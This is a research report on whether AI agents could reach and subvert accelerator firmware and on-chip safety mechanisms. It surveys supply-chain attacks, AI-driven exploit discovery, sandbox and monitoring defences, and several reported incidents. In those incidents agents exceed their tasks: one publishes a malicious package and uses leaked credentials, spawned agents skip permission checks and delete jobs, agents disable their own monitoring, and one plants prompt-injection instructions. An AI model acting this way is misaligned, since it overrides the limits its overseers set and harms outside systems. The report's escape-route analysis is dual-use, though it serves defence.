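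Researchers have put malicious firmware on a GPU, though not one from a data center. *FAARM* (2025) describes an earlier attack on Arm's Mali GPUs, called MOLE. An attacker who controlled a device's kernel could load altered firmware onto the GPU at startup, then read memory that was meant to be secure and change the results of computations. NVIDIA's chips also load firmware from the host, but they rely on a signature check that should stop such an attack. *FAARM* proposes adding similar authentication, along with attestation, to Mali GPUs.

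AMD's mistake is a reason not to treat the check as infallible. NVIDIA's GPUs, like AMD's processors, start from permanent code that the manufacturer can't easily change after sale. All chips of one model share that code, so a flaw in it could affect every one of them. AMD's flaw also matters for GPUs because the H100's confidential-computing mode works only with a host processor that can protect virtual machines itself. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) names AMD's technology as one of two that qualify. On an AMD host without the fix, a customer would have less reason to trust the processor's protection of virtual machines, even if the GPU's firmware were sound.

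### No known implant in a data-center GPU

A web search and a search of research preprints in early December 2026 found no publicly documented implant in data-center GPU firmware. These two searches could easily have missed a case described under an unusual name or in a report for paying customers, and they could not have found an implant that nobody has noticed or that a company or government has kept secret.

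Malware can run on a GPU without altering its firmware. CIO's *New Linux rootkit leverages GPUs for stealth* describes Jellyfish, a proof of concept that ran on a graphics card's processors and used its memory. PC Gamer's *AMD, Nvidia, and Intel GPUs could be capable of hosting malicious code* reports that someone had apparently sold a similar technique on a hacking forum. Both involve ordinary programs that an attacker loads into the GPU's working memory.

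The absence of reported implants could mean that the defenses work or that few people have looked. How reassuring it should be depends on how likely investigators were to find an implant if one existed, so the first step is to ask how hard anyone has searched. As an illustration, suppose a defender initially sees a 20 percent chance that at least one implant exists. If investigators would have found and reported it nine times out of ten, the absence of reports should lower the estimate to about 2 percent. If they would have done so only one time in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 18 percent.

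Past attacks and published flaws provide evidence that the defenses work. LoJax and iLOBleed both depended on protections that were badly configured or out of date, whereas a data-center GPU checks its firmware using permanent code that the owner can't misconfigure. The published VBIOS flaws allow denial of service but not control. Management controllers have weaker protection, but they are also harder to subvert completely than the number of flaws suggests. In *Lights Out*, Moore (2026) found that it was hard to get from full control of a controller's operating system to its firmware, and harder to reach the host from there.

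The evidence that few people have looked is stronger. Before 2018 there was no published case of a UEFI implant on a victim's computer either, but ESET notes that leaked documents had already revealed at least two such tools. Management controllers had a similar history. Moore counts twelve years between the US government's first alert about their design, in July 2013, and their first entry in CISA's catalog. *Lights Out BMC Research*, from runZero, the company Moore founded, says researchers rarely went back to the controllers' core protocol in those years. When Moore's team did so with the help of language models, it confirmed 123 flaws and drafted 35 advisories for eight vendors. The team reports that the language-model work took about a month.

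GPU firmware has had less scrutiny than a computer's UEFI firmware, which investigators can copy and compare with a clean version using tools that security companies have refined for years. Jellyfish's developers said that no tools existed for analyzing malware on GPUs. That claim is old, and they were promoting their own work, but several of the H100's security processors are still largely undocumented, which makes it hard for investigators to recognize when one is behaving abnormally.

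Attackers may also have had no reason to target GPU firmware. A spy who wants a model's weights or a customer's data can usually get them from the host, and an implant in the management controller already survives a reinstalled operating system. In its 2019 Cloudborne research, Eclypsium showed that an implant in a rented server's controller could remain when the next customer took over. Malicious GPU firmware would be much harder to build and would give most criminals little more. That could change if on-chip safety mechanisms become common, because disabling one would be a reason to attack the chip itself. Almost no such mechanisms existed during the period in which no attacks on GPU firmware were recorded.

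The record is decent evidence against widespread implants in data-center GPUs, since tampering on thousands of machines would probably have caused failures that somebody investigated. It is weak evidence about a single careful attack, and weaker still about whether a skilled attacker with a new motive would succeed. Attestation should make a future lack of reported implants stronger evidence, because replaced or outdated firmware on a Blackwell GPU, for example, should show up as a mismatch in NVIDIA's monitoring service. But a measurement the chip takes when it loads its firmware would still look normal if an attacker exploited that firmware an hour later.

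## Supply-chain compromises

A supply-chain compromise is tampering with software or hardware before it reaches its user. CISA's *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021) describes the usual software case, in which an intruder gets into a vendor's network and corrupts a product before the vendor sends it to customers. Attestation can't reveal tampering that happened before a chip's maker released the firmware, because the maker's reference values would match the tampered version.

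Signatures have the same weakness, since they don't prove that the manufacturer knew what was in the firmware. If an intruder changes firmware *F* into *F′* before the manufacturer signs it, the manufacturer computes the hash *H*(*F′*, *v*), where *v* is the version number, signs the hash, and ships the altered firmware with a valid signature. Rollback protection doesn't help, because the version number is new.

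An agent that got hostile code into a genuine firmware release would meet the first three of the five conditions once its operator installed the update, without having to escape a container or defeat a signature check. None of the cases below went that far, but they show how much access each way into the supply chain requires.

### Public packages

Programmers build products partly from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public registries. On the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main registry for Python, anyone with an account can publish a package without prior review.

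PyTorch is an open-source library for building and training AI models. In December 2022, its nightly version, a daily test release, relied on torchtriton, a package that helps compile programs for GPUs. PyTorch kept this package on its own server. According to PyTorch (2022), somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and the standard installer downloaded it instead of the real one. The attacker needed only a PyPI account. The malicious package could copy system details and private files, including login keys, from Linux machines where users had installed the nightly version between December 25 and 30. Stable releases were not affected. PyTorch learned of the package on December 30, renamed its own, and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI to prevent the same attack.

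The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024 took far more patience. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux, and a single volunteer had maintained it for years. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful work in late 2021, became a trusted co-maintainer, and in February 2024 published a release with a hidden backdoor that threatened the remote-login service on some servers. *Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025) includes the case in its comparison of three major attacks because the attacker got in mainly through people.

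Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor about five weeks later, after noticing that remote logins had become slightly slower. By then it had reached test editions of several Linux distributions, but few stable ones. The distributions went back to an older version of the software. If Freund had ignored the delay, the backdoor would probably have spread to many of the Linux servers that host accelerators, which would have threatened the second condition but not the third.

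### Build systems

An attacker who controls a vendor's build system, the machines that turn source code into a finished product, can get the vendor to sign and deliver malicious code.

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks. SolarWinds traced the first suspicious activity on its systems to September 2019. The intruders tested whether they could alter Orion in October, and from February 20, 2020, they inserted a backdoor into its releases. As Krebs on Security (2021) explains, their tool replaced source files during the build, just before compilation, so developers who checked the stored source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it out as a normal update.

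About 33,000 customers used Orion, and fewer than 18,000 of them may have installed the backdoor, according to Krebs on Security (2020). SolarWinds later said that the intruders had targeted far fewer. The intruders removed their code from the build system in June 2020, but nobody identified the backdoor until December, almost ten months after it first went out. FireEye, a security company that used Orion, discovered it. FireEye announced that intruders had broken into its network, and SolarWinds disclosed the compromise five days later. SolarWinds released clean versions and helped customers upgrade.

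In 2026 attackers compromised Trivy, an open-source tool that developers use to scan their software for known flaws. Microsoft (2026) reports that the attack affected the scanner and two add-ons that run it automatically on GitHub, the main platform for sharing code. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Trivy's maintainer Aqua Security, says attackers used a mistake in the settings of Trivy's automated build pipeline to steal a privileged access token in late February. Aqua replaced its credentials on March 1 but missed some. On March 19 an attacker used a stolen service account to make Trivy's automation publish a malicious release that stole users' credentials. The attacker also redirected the add-ons' version labels to malicious code, so pipelines that already used those versions ran it without any change by their owners.

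Aqua says its team contained the attack in about three hours, though one of the add-ons remained unsafe for about 12. The attacker still had access and published two more malicious versions on March 22. Aqua then brought in outside investigators and revoked credentials throughout its open-source projects. It found no sign that the attack had reached its commercial products. Aqua builds those on separate systems and adds changes from the open-source version only after a delay and a security review.

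The SolarWinds compromise took months to discover and the Trivy compromise took hours, partly because the SolarWinds intruders were unusually skilled. Another reason is that anyone could inspect Trivy's code and change history, while SolarWinds' customers received a finished product. NVIDIA's GPU firmware also reaches customers as a finished product, so a compromise of its build system could go unnoticed for a long time.

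### Signing keys

A thief with a vendor's signing key can sign malware without access to the vendor's build system. In February 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and began to leak what it had stolen. INCIBE's *NVIDIA suffers cybersecurity incident* (2022) lists employee passwords, proprietary information and two expired signing certificates, which identified Windows software as NVIDIA's. Lapsus$ also had the certificates' private keys, so anyone who obtained the leaked files could sign software in NVIDIA's name.

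The two stolen certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* explains that Windows still accepted drivers signed with the older one because Microsoft had made an exception in 2015 to keep old devices working. Within about a week of the first news of the theft, researchers searching a database of suspicious files had found malware signed with that certificate, including a password-stealing tool. Sophos, a security company, later mentioned an attack in which criminals used a malicious driver signed with a stolen NVIDIA certificate. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* relays advice that administrators block both certificates until Microsoft revoked them, though revocation could also stop some genuine old drivers from working.

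The stolen keys could help an attacker take control of a Windows host, which is the second condition. They could not sign GPU firmware, which the chip checks against a different key. None of these accounts mentions the theft of a firmware key, and a demand by Lapsus$ suggests that the group didn't have one. It told NVIDIA to publish new firmware that removed the cryptocurrency-mining limit from its graphics cards. With the key, the group could have tried to make and sign that firmware itself. The demand is also a rare real example of attackers trying to remove a usage limit built into a GPU.

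### Hardware

CISA describes a 2012 case in which researchers from a large US software company, who were investigating counterfeit software, found malware on 20 percent of the new computers they tested. Someone had installed it after the computers left the factory, while a distributor, transporter or reseller had them. The attacker needed physical access to the computers, and the researchers found the malware only because they tested new ones. It was ordinary malware, which an owner could remove by reinstalling the computer's software from a clean copy.

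Malicious hardware would be much harder to find and remove, but the best-known report of it is disputed. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had hidden tiny chips on server boards made for Supermicro. It said the chips were connected to the boards' management controllers and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. All three named companies denied the report, Apple and Amazon in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' denials. An outside firm hired by Supermicro tested the company's boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published another article in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected.

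Nobody has publicly produced one of the altered boards, so the story shouldn't count as a confirmed case. It also has little bearing on an AI agent, which could not add a chip to a circuit board without human help.

### An agent as an insider

*Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2023), from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists a developer's personnel among the ways attackers can get into its products. An AI agent that writes or reviews a company's code is in a similar position. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper of Datadog, describes an AI system that screens nearly 10,000 of the company's proposed code changes a week for malicious content. It also counts more than 10,000 public pipelines that use a single AI add-on. These figures are for ordinary software, but teams that write drivers and firmware can use the same kinds of tools.

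Jia Tan contributed to XZ Utils for more than a year before publishing a first release, whereas a company may give an agent access to its code in an afternoon. If copies of one model both write and review a change, they may share a blind spot or a bad intention. An agent is easier to supervise than an employee in some ways, because a company can record everything the agent does and limit each task to a few files. The danger an agent could pose as an insider depends mainly on whether it can approve and publish its own work.

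A campaign in early 2026 shows how much those permissions matter. StepSecurity identified a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw that searched public projects for badly configured pipelines between February 21 and March 2. The account described itself as an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, though nobody has established how much a person directed it. It ran code in one Datadog project's pipeline and added a harmless change on a separate branch. It couldn't alter the main code or any release, because Datadog requires changes to the main code to be proposed and reviewed, doesn't let automated processes approve proposals, and restricts who can change release labels. The attack exposed no important credentials, and Datadog fixed the pipeline the same day.

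In two messages, the account also planted instructions for an AI system that sorts Datadog's incoming reports. The model detected the attempt and did not follow the instructions. But such attempts sometimes succeed. Hamsen and colleagues cite an Anthropic estimate that an attacker with 100 tries had a 21.7 percent chance of manipulating Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. An agent with no bad intentions could therefore still act as an insider for an attacker.

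According to SC Media, Trivy was the most severely affected project in hackerbot-claw's campaign. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* calls it "highly likely" that the March attacker used the token stolen in February. If both are right, an AI agent took the first step towards one of the year's most serious supply-chain attacks. But there is no evidence that an agent carried out the March attack itself. The malware used in March carried the name of TeamPCP, a known criminal group, and Aqua considers that attribution plausible.

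### The package that Claude Mythos 5 published

The evidence is much better for a package that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, published during a cybersecurity test. The model's task was to break into a fictional company. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model found instructions telling the company's developers to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. It created an account, published a malicious package under that name, and waited for its target to install it.

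PyPI's automatic defenses removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that inspect new packages. One company's scanner leaked credentials, which the model used to get into that company's live database. Anthropic learned of the incident only in July, when it searched about 141,000 old test records after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own agents.

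In July Anthropic said the model had believed it was in a simulation, and mainly blamed the test setup. By September it had revised that explanation. When it showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run in isolation, they judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly recognized such signs only about 1 percent of the time. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing and that the model had acted recklessly. It found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything.

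The incident shows that an agent can carry out every step of a public-package attack without human help. Like the attack on PyTorch, it depended on a name that nobody had registered on PyPI. The incident is very weak evidence about vendor firmware, because an attack on accelerator firmware would normally require at least one step that the model didn't take: altering an existing product, getting a change past a reviewer, entering a build system or obtaining a signing key. The model was also running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products. However, most of what it lacked was access, and a company that used the same model to write firmware would give it some of that access.

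### Controls on building and signing

A build is reproducible if the same source code always produces exactly the same file, bit for bit. The vendor can then compile source code *S* on two separately managed systems and release the result only if

*H*(build<sub>1</sub>(*S*)) = *H*(build<sub>2</sub>(*S*)).

The intruders at SolarWinds changed files on the build system but not in the stored source, so compiling that source on a clean second system would have produced a different hash. Hamer and colleagues list this method, known as reproducible builds, as a way to detect tampering with build systems. It doesn't detect malicious code in the source itself, because both systems would compile that code and produce the same hash. Outsiders can't repeat the build of closed firmware, so the manufacturer has to run the second system itself or give an auditor access to the source.

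A provenance record is a signed statement of which source code and build system produced a file. In the XZ Utils case, some of the malicious code was in the published release but not in the project's public source code, and a check that the release came only from that source could have exposed the difference. Aqua promised provenance records for Trivy after the March attack. Those records alone would not have been enough, because the attacker used Trivy's own release automation, which would have produced a genuine record. Users' software would also have had to check that somebody had reviewed the recorded version of the source. Aqua also advises users to identify the add-ons by the hash of their exact code, because an attacker can't point a hash at different code, as they can with a version label.

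Review by a second party is the main protection against malicious source code, whether a person or an agent wrote it. The reviewer has to be independent of the author. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they too accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Its newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behavior reliably. For firmware, a sensible rule is that no agent may approve a change written by a copy of itself, and that a person must approve anything that affects startup, signature checks or a safety mechanism. Human review can also fail, because a tired reviewer can miss a subtle flaw and an author can present a deliberate one as an honest mistake.

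Manufacturers can keep signing keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs files on request but never reveals the key. Thieves who copy a company's files, as Lapsus$ did at NVIDIA, can't take a key that exists only inside such a device. But an intruder who controls the systems that send it requests may still get a malicious file signed, so the device should require several people to approve each release. Even with a fully protected key, SolarWinds would have signed its altered update unless the approvers had first compared two builds.

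A stolen firmware key would be harder to deal with than NVIDIA's stolen certificates. Microsoft can block a stolen certificate with a Windows update, but the public key that matches a firmware key may be fixed in the chip's circuits. Manufacturers have to plan for this before they make the chip by including spare keys and a way to disable the first one permanently.

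## What AI agents have done, and where their code runs

If an agent tampered with a firmware release, that release could reach an accelerator no matter where the agent was running. More direct routes to the accelerator start from the machine that runs the agent's commands, so where those commands run matters as much as the agent's skill.

### Where the commands run

Most agents probably work in a sandbox that has no accelerator, because editing files, compiling programs and browsing the web need only an ordinary processor. An agent in such a sandbox doesn't meet the first condition. It would have to break out and then cross one or more networks to reach the servers that run its model. Those servers may belong to another company.

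Anthropic uses this arrangement for its riskiest tests. It moved high-risk cybersecurity tests to sandboxes with stronger isolation after several of its models, including the one that uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, got into real systems from misconfigured sandboxes. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the company also has unreleased models search its virtualization systems for ways out. Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken through the sandbox boundary to reach unauthorized external resources, but models had exploited faulty settings in several sandboxes without compromising any outside system. In Anthropic's tests, then, mistakes in setting up sandboxes have been a bigger problem than flaws in the isolation software.

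Some agents are given a GPU, for instance to train a small model or to test a faster way of doing a calculation. The driver flaws and Rowhammer attacks are relevant in these cases. But full control of that GPU would not affect a safety mechanism on the chips that run the agent's own model, unless that model is small and runs on the same GPU as the agent's experiments.

Searches in early December 2026 found no laboratory's account of how it separates the GPUs it uses for experiments from those that serve its models. The separation matters because, if both groups are in one cluster under the same administrator accounts, an agent that stole an administrator's login could move from one group to the other.

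The first condition clearly holds only for an agent that operates the cluster where its developer trains or serves it. Such an agent might start and stop jobs, update drivers and investigate failed machines. If its operator has given it administrator rights on the hosts, it may also meet the second condition without exploiting any flaw.

AI labs say little about how common this is. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that it uses its most capable models extensively for internal research and engineering, and that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases. An agent that writes code for a cluster has less power than one that administers the cluster, because someone else can review the code before it runs.

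The same Risk Report describes a case much closer to administration, which the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, lists as an instance of "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources." An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic wasn't monitoring the employee's use of the model or the additional agents, and found out only because of the deletions. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

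This case may not have met the first condition, because the cluster with sensitive resources may not have been the one running the agent's own model. But an employee created the situation unintentionally, so the condition is hard to dismiss as far-fetched. Anthropic takes the general threat seriously. Its February 2026 risk report has a section on "persistent rogue internal deployment", in which a model keeps running inside a company without permission. The April report covers a model that uses powerful access within an organization to tamper with that organization's systems.

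Even an agent with administrator rights would have trouble telling which chips will compute its next word. Developers split a large model across several chips and run many copies of it, and a serving system distributes requests among the copies. To escape an on-chip limit reliably, the agent would have to alter many chips or interfere with the serving system.

### How well models find and exploit flaws

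An agent without administrator rights has to gain them, often through a flaw in the kernel or in one of its drivers. AI models got much better at finding and exploiting such flaws during 2026.

Early in the year Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic, told a security conference that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had found several remotely exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel. Carlini had never found one before. The flaw described in most detail was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. It was in Linux's code for sharing files over a network, and an attacker who could connect to an affected server could use it to read sensitive kernel memory. The flaw had been there since 2003 and is now fixed by a kernel patch.

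*Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, an account of the talk, lists five kernel flaws that Carlini had fixed or reported by then. He also had several hundred unchecked crashes. According to the account, the model was Claude Opus 4.6, then less than two months old, and models from six and eight months earlier could find only a small fraction of the same flaws.

When a company publishes a patch, attackers can study what it changes, work out the flaw it fixes, and exploit that flaw on machines that haven't installed the patch. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* reported how quickly a model could do this. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 Windows kernel flaws disclosed in January and February, after the model's training data ended. The model crashed Windows with 18 of them and produced eight distinct exploits that raised a program's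 privileges. The first working demonstration took 31 minutes, and the slowest exploit took about 5.7 hours. The eight exploits cost about $15,700 in total, or roughly $2,000 each.

Crashing a machine is much less serious than controlling it, and the model got from a crash to control in fewer than half of the cases. Even so, the result gives GPU operators less time to install updates. Operators who wait a month to install a driver update are relying on attackers to need weeks for this kind of work, which a model has done in hours. Anthropic's test didn't include GPU drivers, but the same approach should work on them, because NVIDIA also publishes bulletins about flaws in older versions.

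Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) is a Linux flaw, found by an AI system, that can affect the sandboxes agents use. It was a logic error in the kernel's cryptographic code that let anyone who could run a program on an affected machine become its administrator and, Techzine reports, escape from a container. Bugcrowd, a company that runs programs for reporting software flaws, says an AI system from the security firm Theori found it in about an hour. The makers of the affected Linux versions released patches, but attackers have exploited the flaw. Bugcrowd put sandboxes where AI runs code in the highest risk group. Sandboxes that don't share the host's kernel were not affected, and giving each customer a separate virtual machine contained the damage.

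The largest result came in November, when OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated system that looks for flaws in the Linux kernel, tests whether an attacker could exploit them, and writes patches. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), quoting Axios, says the system used a model called GPT-6 Cyber and identified 1,724 flaws. It exploited 948 of them to gain administrator rights, using at least ten previously unknown techniques. The run cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,270 per exploited flaw. Human researchers reviewed the findings before sending them to the kernel's maintainers with proposed fixes.

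All 948 are privilege-escalation flaws, the kind an agent could use to meet the second condition on a server where containers share the host's kernel. An attacker needs only one that works on the target machine. OpenAI's run should leave fewer of them for others to find, but only on machines whose owners install the patches. Nobody knows how many similar flaws remain in the kernel.

### A hardened network without defenders

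An agent whose sandbox has no accelerator would have to get through a company's network before it could attack the right server. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures this skill on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into by planning and carrying out a long series of steps. In April 2026, the institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, and that it succeeded in three of ten attempts.

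On December 1, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described results on a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute built the range with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The designers followed many standard defensive practices and, unlike in earlier ranges, did not plant a weak route for the models to find.

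| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models did original security research, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. Twelve successes in twelve runs is a small sample, and a model that succeeded 78 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of the same result. Even a 78 percent success rate would be more than enough for an attacker who can try again for $168.

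Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fullest account of the conditions. OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards were off. The range had automated defenses but no security team, cloud systems or real users. The models had no login credentials or internet access, but a setup error gave them more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. In effect, they began as attackers who already had a foothold in the network.

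Some of these conditions matter less for an agent at an AI company than for an outside attacker. An agent that works inside its developer's network already has a foothold, so the setup error made the test more like the agent's real situation. The result is also still relevant despite the missing safeguards, because laboratories run some of their own tests without them. The lack of a security team is a much bigger limitation, because the test doesn't measure whether either model could have gone unnoticed for 15 hours. A laboratory that watches its network might have cut the agent off long before it finished. The test also didn't involve accelerator firmware, so it is evidence about reaching and controlling hosts, not about the third condition.

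### What the sceptics get right

When Anthropic published Mythos Preview's findings, sceptics argued that the company had mixed a few respectable but ordinary discoveries with many more bugs that attackers could hardly use. Carlini's unchecked crashes made this suspicion reasonable, since many crashes never lead to anything worse. OpenAI's run is good evidence against it, at least for the Linux kernel, because the system gained administrator rights with 948 of its 1,724 flaws. The real attacks that used Copy Fail are further evidence that criminals can use some AI-found flaws. Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, also reports Google's finding that AI-discovered flaws are more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely.

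Critics are also partly right that models rediscover what people already know. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, notes that people were already publicly discussing a third of the Linux flaws OpenAI's model found. If that share applies to the 948, more than 600 were not under public discussion. The flaws that were can still do harm, because most attacks use known flaws that somebody has failed to patch.

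Sceptics have also said that cheaper public models can match Mythos. If so, Mythos is less special than Anthropic suggested, but defenders have more to worry about. Axios reported in June that some open-source models were finding bugs at a similar level. TechSpot (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped find more than 1,000 critical flaws in major open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. It also reports that the number of security flaws fixed in each Linux release has risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000. A rise that large suggests that AI is not mostly producing false alarms, though many of the flaws counted would not give an attacker control of a machine.

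The sceptics' case is strongest for hardened targets. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
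| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty levels are only rough predictions, since GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. But it solved none of the elite challenges, and Irregular concludes that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. In at least one success, against a browser component, the testers had turned off a protection that users normally have, so a real attacker would have needed another flaw.

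Irregular's and the AI Security Institute's findings on GPT-6 Astra may be compatible. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it either develops working exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plans and carries out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. The institute's test is strong evidence of the second. A company network has many machines and settings, and an attacker can succeed through any combination of small weaknesses. The failures Irregular reported involve individual products that their makers have hardened, and an accelerator's signature check is more like one of those products than like a company network.

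### From kernel flaws to accelerator firmware

Two searches in early December 2026 found no public report of an AI model discovering a flaw in GPU drivers or firmware. This is only weak evidence that no model has done so, because companies often don't say how a flaw was found. The 98 driver flaws that NVIDIA fixed in September may include some that a model found.

The closest public results come from other kinds of firmware, such as the management-controller flaws that Moore's team found with the help of language models. In November, Geller reported similar success with internet-connected devices, which also run firmware (*AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, 2026). Many such devices have weaker protection than a data-center GPU, so these results are better evidence of models' ability to analyze firmware than of how well an accelerator would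 resist those models.

Skill at exploiting Linux kernel flaws should carry over fairly well to GPU drivers, which have many of the same kinds of flaw. A system that can exploit 948 kernel flaws in one run could very likely find at least one in NVIDIA's open driver code.

Firmware is harder to attack, mainly because attempts are harder to test. The secrecy of its source code is a smaller obstacle, since a model can sometimes work from the finished program alone, as GPT-6 Astra did when it found a flaw in an up-to-date phone by reverse-engineering parts of its system. A system that looks for kernel flaws can try an idea on a virtual machine, crash it, and start a fresh one within seconds, but work on GPU firmware normally requires a physical GPU, and the security processors give an outsider little information about why an attempt failed. An agent that experimented on its own accelerator would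 probably crash itself before it succeeded. It could learn more from an identical GPU that its operator had provided for other work, so laboratories have good reason to monitor agents' use of experimental GPUs too.

A flaw in the firmware would not necessarily give an agent control of a safety mechanism. OpenAI's system failed to gain administrator rights with 776 of its 1,724 kernel flaws, although the kernel is among the best-studied software. Nobody has published a comparable figure for accelerator firmware, so the kernel results can't be used to estimate the probability of the third condition.

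### Agents that went beyond their tasks

An agent also has to attempt such an attack, either because someone tells it to or because it exceeds the limits of another task. In September, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding contrasts such results with OpenAI's description of the model as better at respecting task boundaries.

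Some incidents were real. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI said some also gained access to its own research computers. In October, the company disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

The July incidents are relevant to the first condition because agents reached machines that their developer had not meant them to use. However, none of the public accounts identifies those machines as the ones running the agents' model. The safety control involved in the October cases was the company's monitoring, not a mechanism in a chip.

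No known public report describes an AI agent altering an accelerator's firmware. However, the December searches for implants in data-center GPU firmware were not aimed at agents in particular. The lack of reports may also be because agents have never had a reason to try. Agents in the known incidents were mostly trying to complete tasks or learn how evaluators scored them, and changing a chip's firmware would have helped with neither.

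## Defences and what each would close

Operators have to combine several defences. Full subversion needs all five conditions, so reliably blocking any one would prevent it, but no single defence is that reliable. It is reasonable to spend money on defences in the order of the conditions, since keeping an agent away from an accelerator also prevents crashes and data theft, whereas detecting altered firmware helps only after an intruder has taken over the host.

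### Keeping agents away from the chips that run them

The cheapest defence is to run an agent's commands on machines that neither serve nor train its model. This doesn't limit most agents, because their work needs only an ordinary processor. But separating the machines helps little if the same administrator accounts work on both groups.

Agents that need a GPU should get one from a separate pool, and only for the length of the job. Every other sandbox should lack the device files that programs use to reach the driver, so that the agent inside can't directly exploit a driver flaw.

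Withholding GPUs from agents is likely to slow them down more in future, because their ordinary tools increasingly run on GPUs too. On December 1, 2026, NVIDIA announced the Vera RTX PRO Server. NVIDIA says the server runs tools built on the company's software libraries up to 200 times faster than a server with only CPUs. Companies that buy such servers will give many more agents direct access to a GPU, but they can still keep those GPUs separate from the ones that run the models.

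An agent that administers a cluster needs access to it, but the operator can withhold the administrator login and have a separate program carry out a short list of requests, such as restarting a job or taking a faulty machine out of service. A person would have to approve any request involving drivers or firmware. The agent would then be slower at unusual repairs, and a flaw in the separate program could give it the rights that the operator withheld.

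### NVIDIA's containment platform

On September 28, 2026, after several laboratories had reported agents escaping from test environments, NVIDIA (2026) announced its Open Agent Safety Platform, a reference design that combines two products. OpenShell is sandbox software that runs agents on NVIDIA's Vera processors. Sentry is a monitoring system that runs on BlueField-4, a network card with its own processors. NVIDIA argues that agent safety needs controls that don't depend on the agent's good behavior, and compares this approach to that of web browsers, which became safe when they stopped trusting the code in web pages.

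NVIDIA's *OpenShell* product page describes limits in the server's kernel on the files and networks available to an agent and any program it writes or starts. A supervisor outside the agent's workload checks outgoing requests, and can let the agent read from a service but not write to it. The supervisor also holds the real passwords and keys and inserts them only after a request passes its checks, so the agent has none in its sandbox to steal. These protections depend on the host's kernel and on OpenShell's own code, in which NVIDIA fixed two flaws in August, each rated 9.9.

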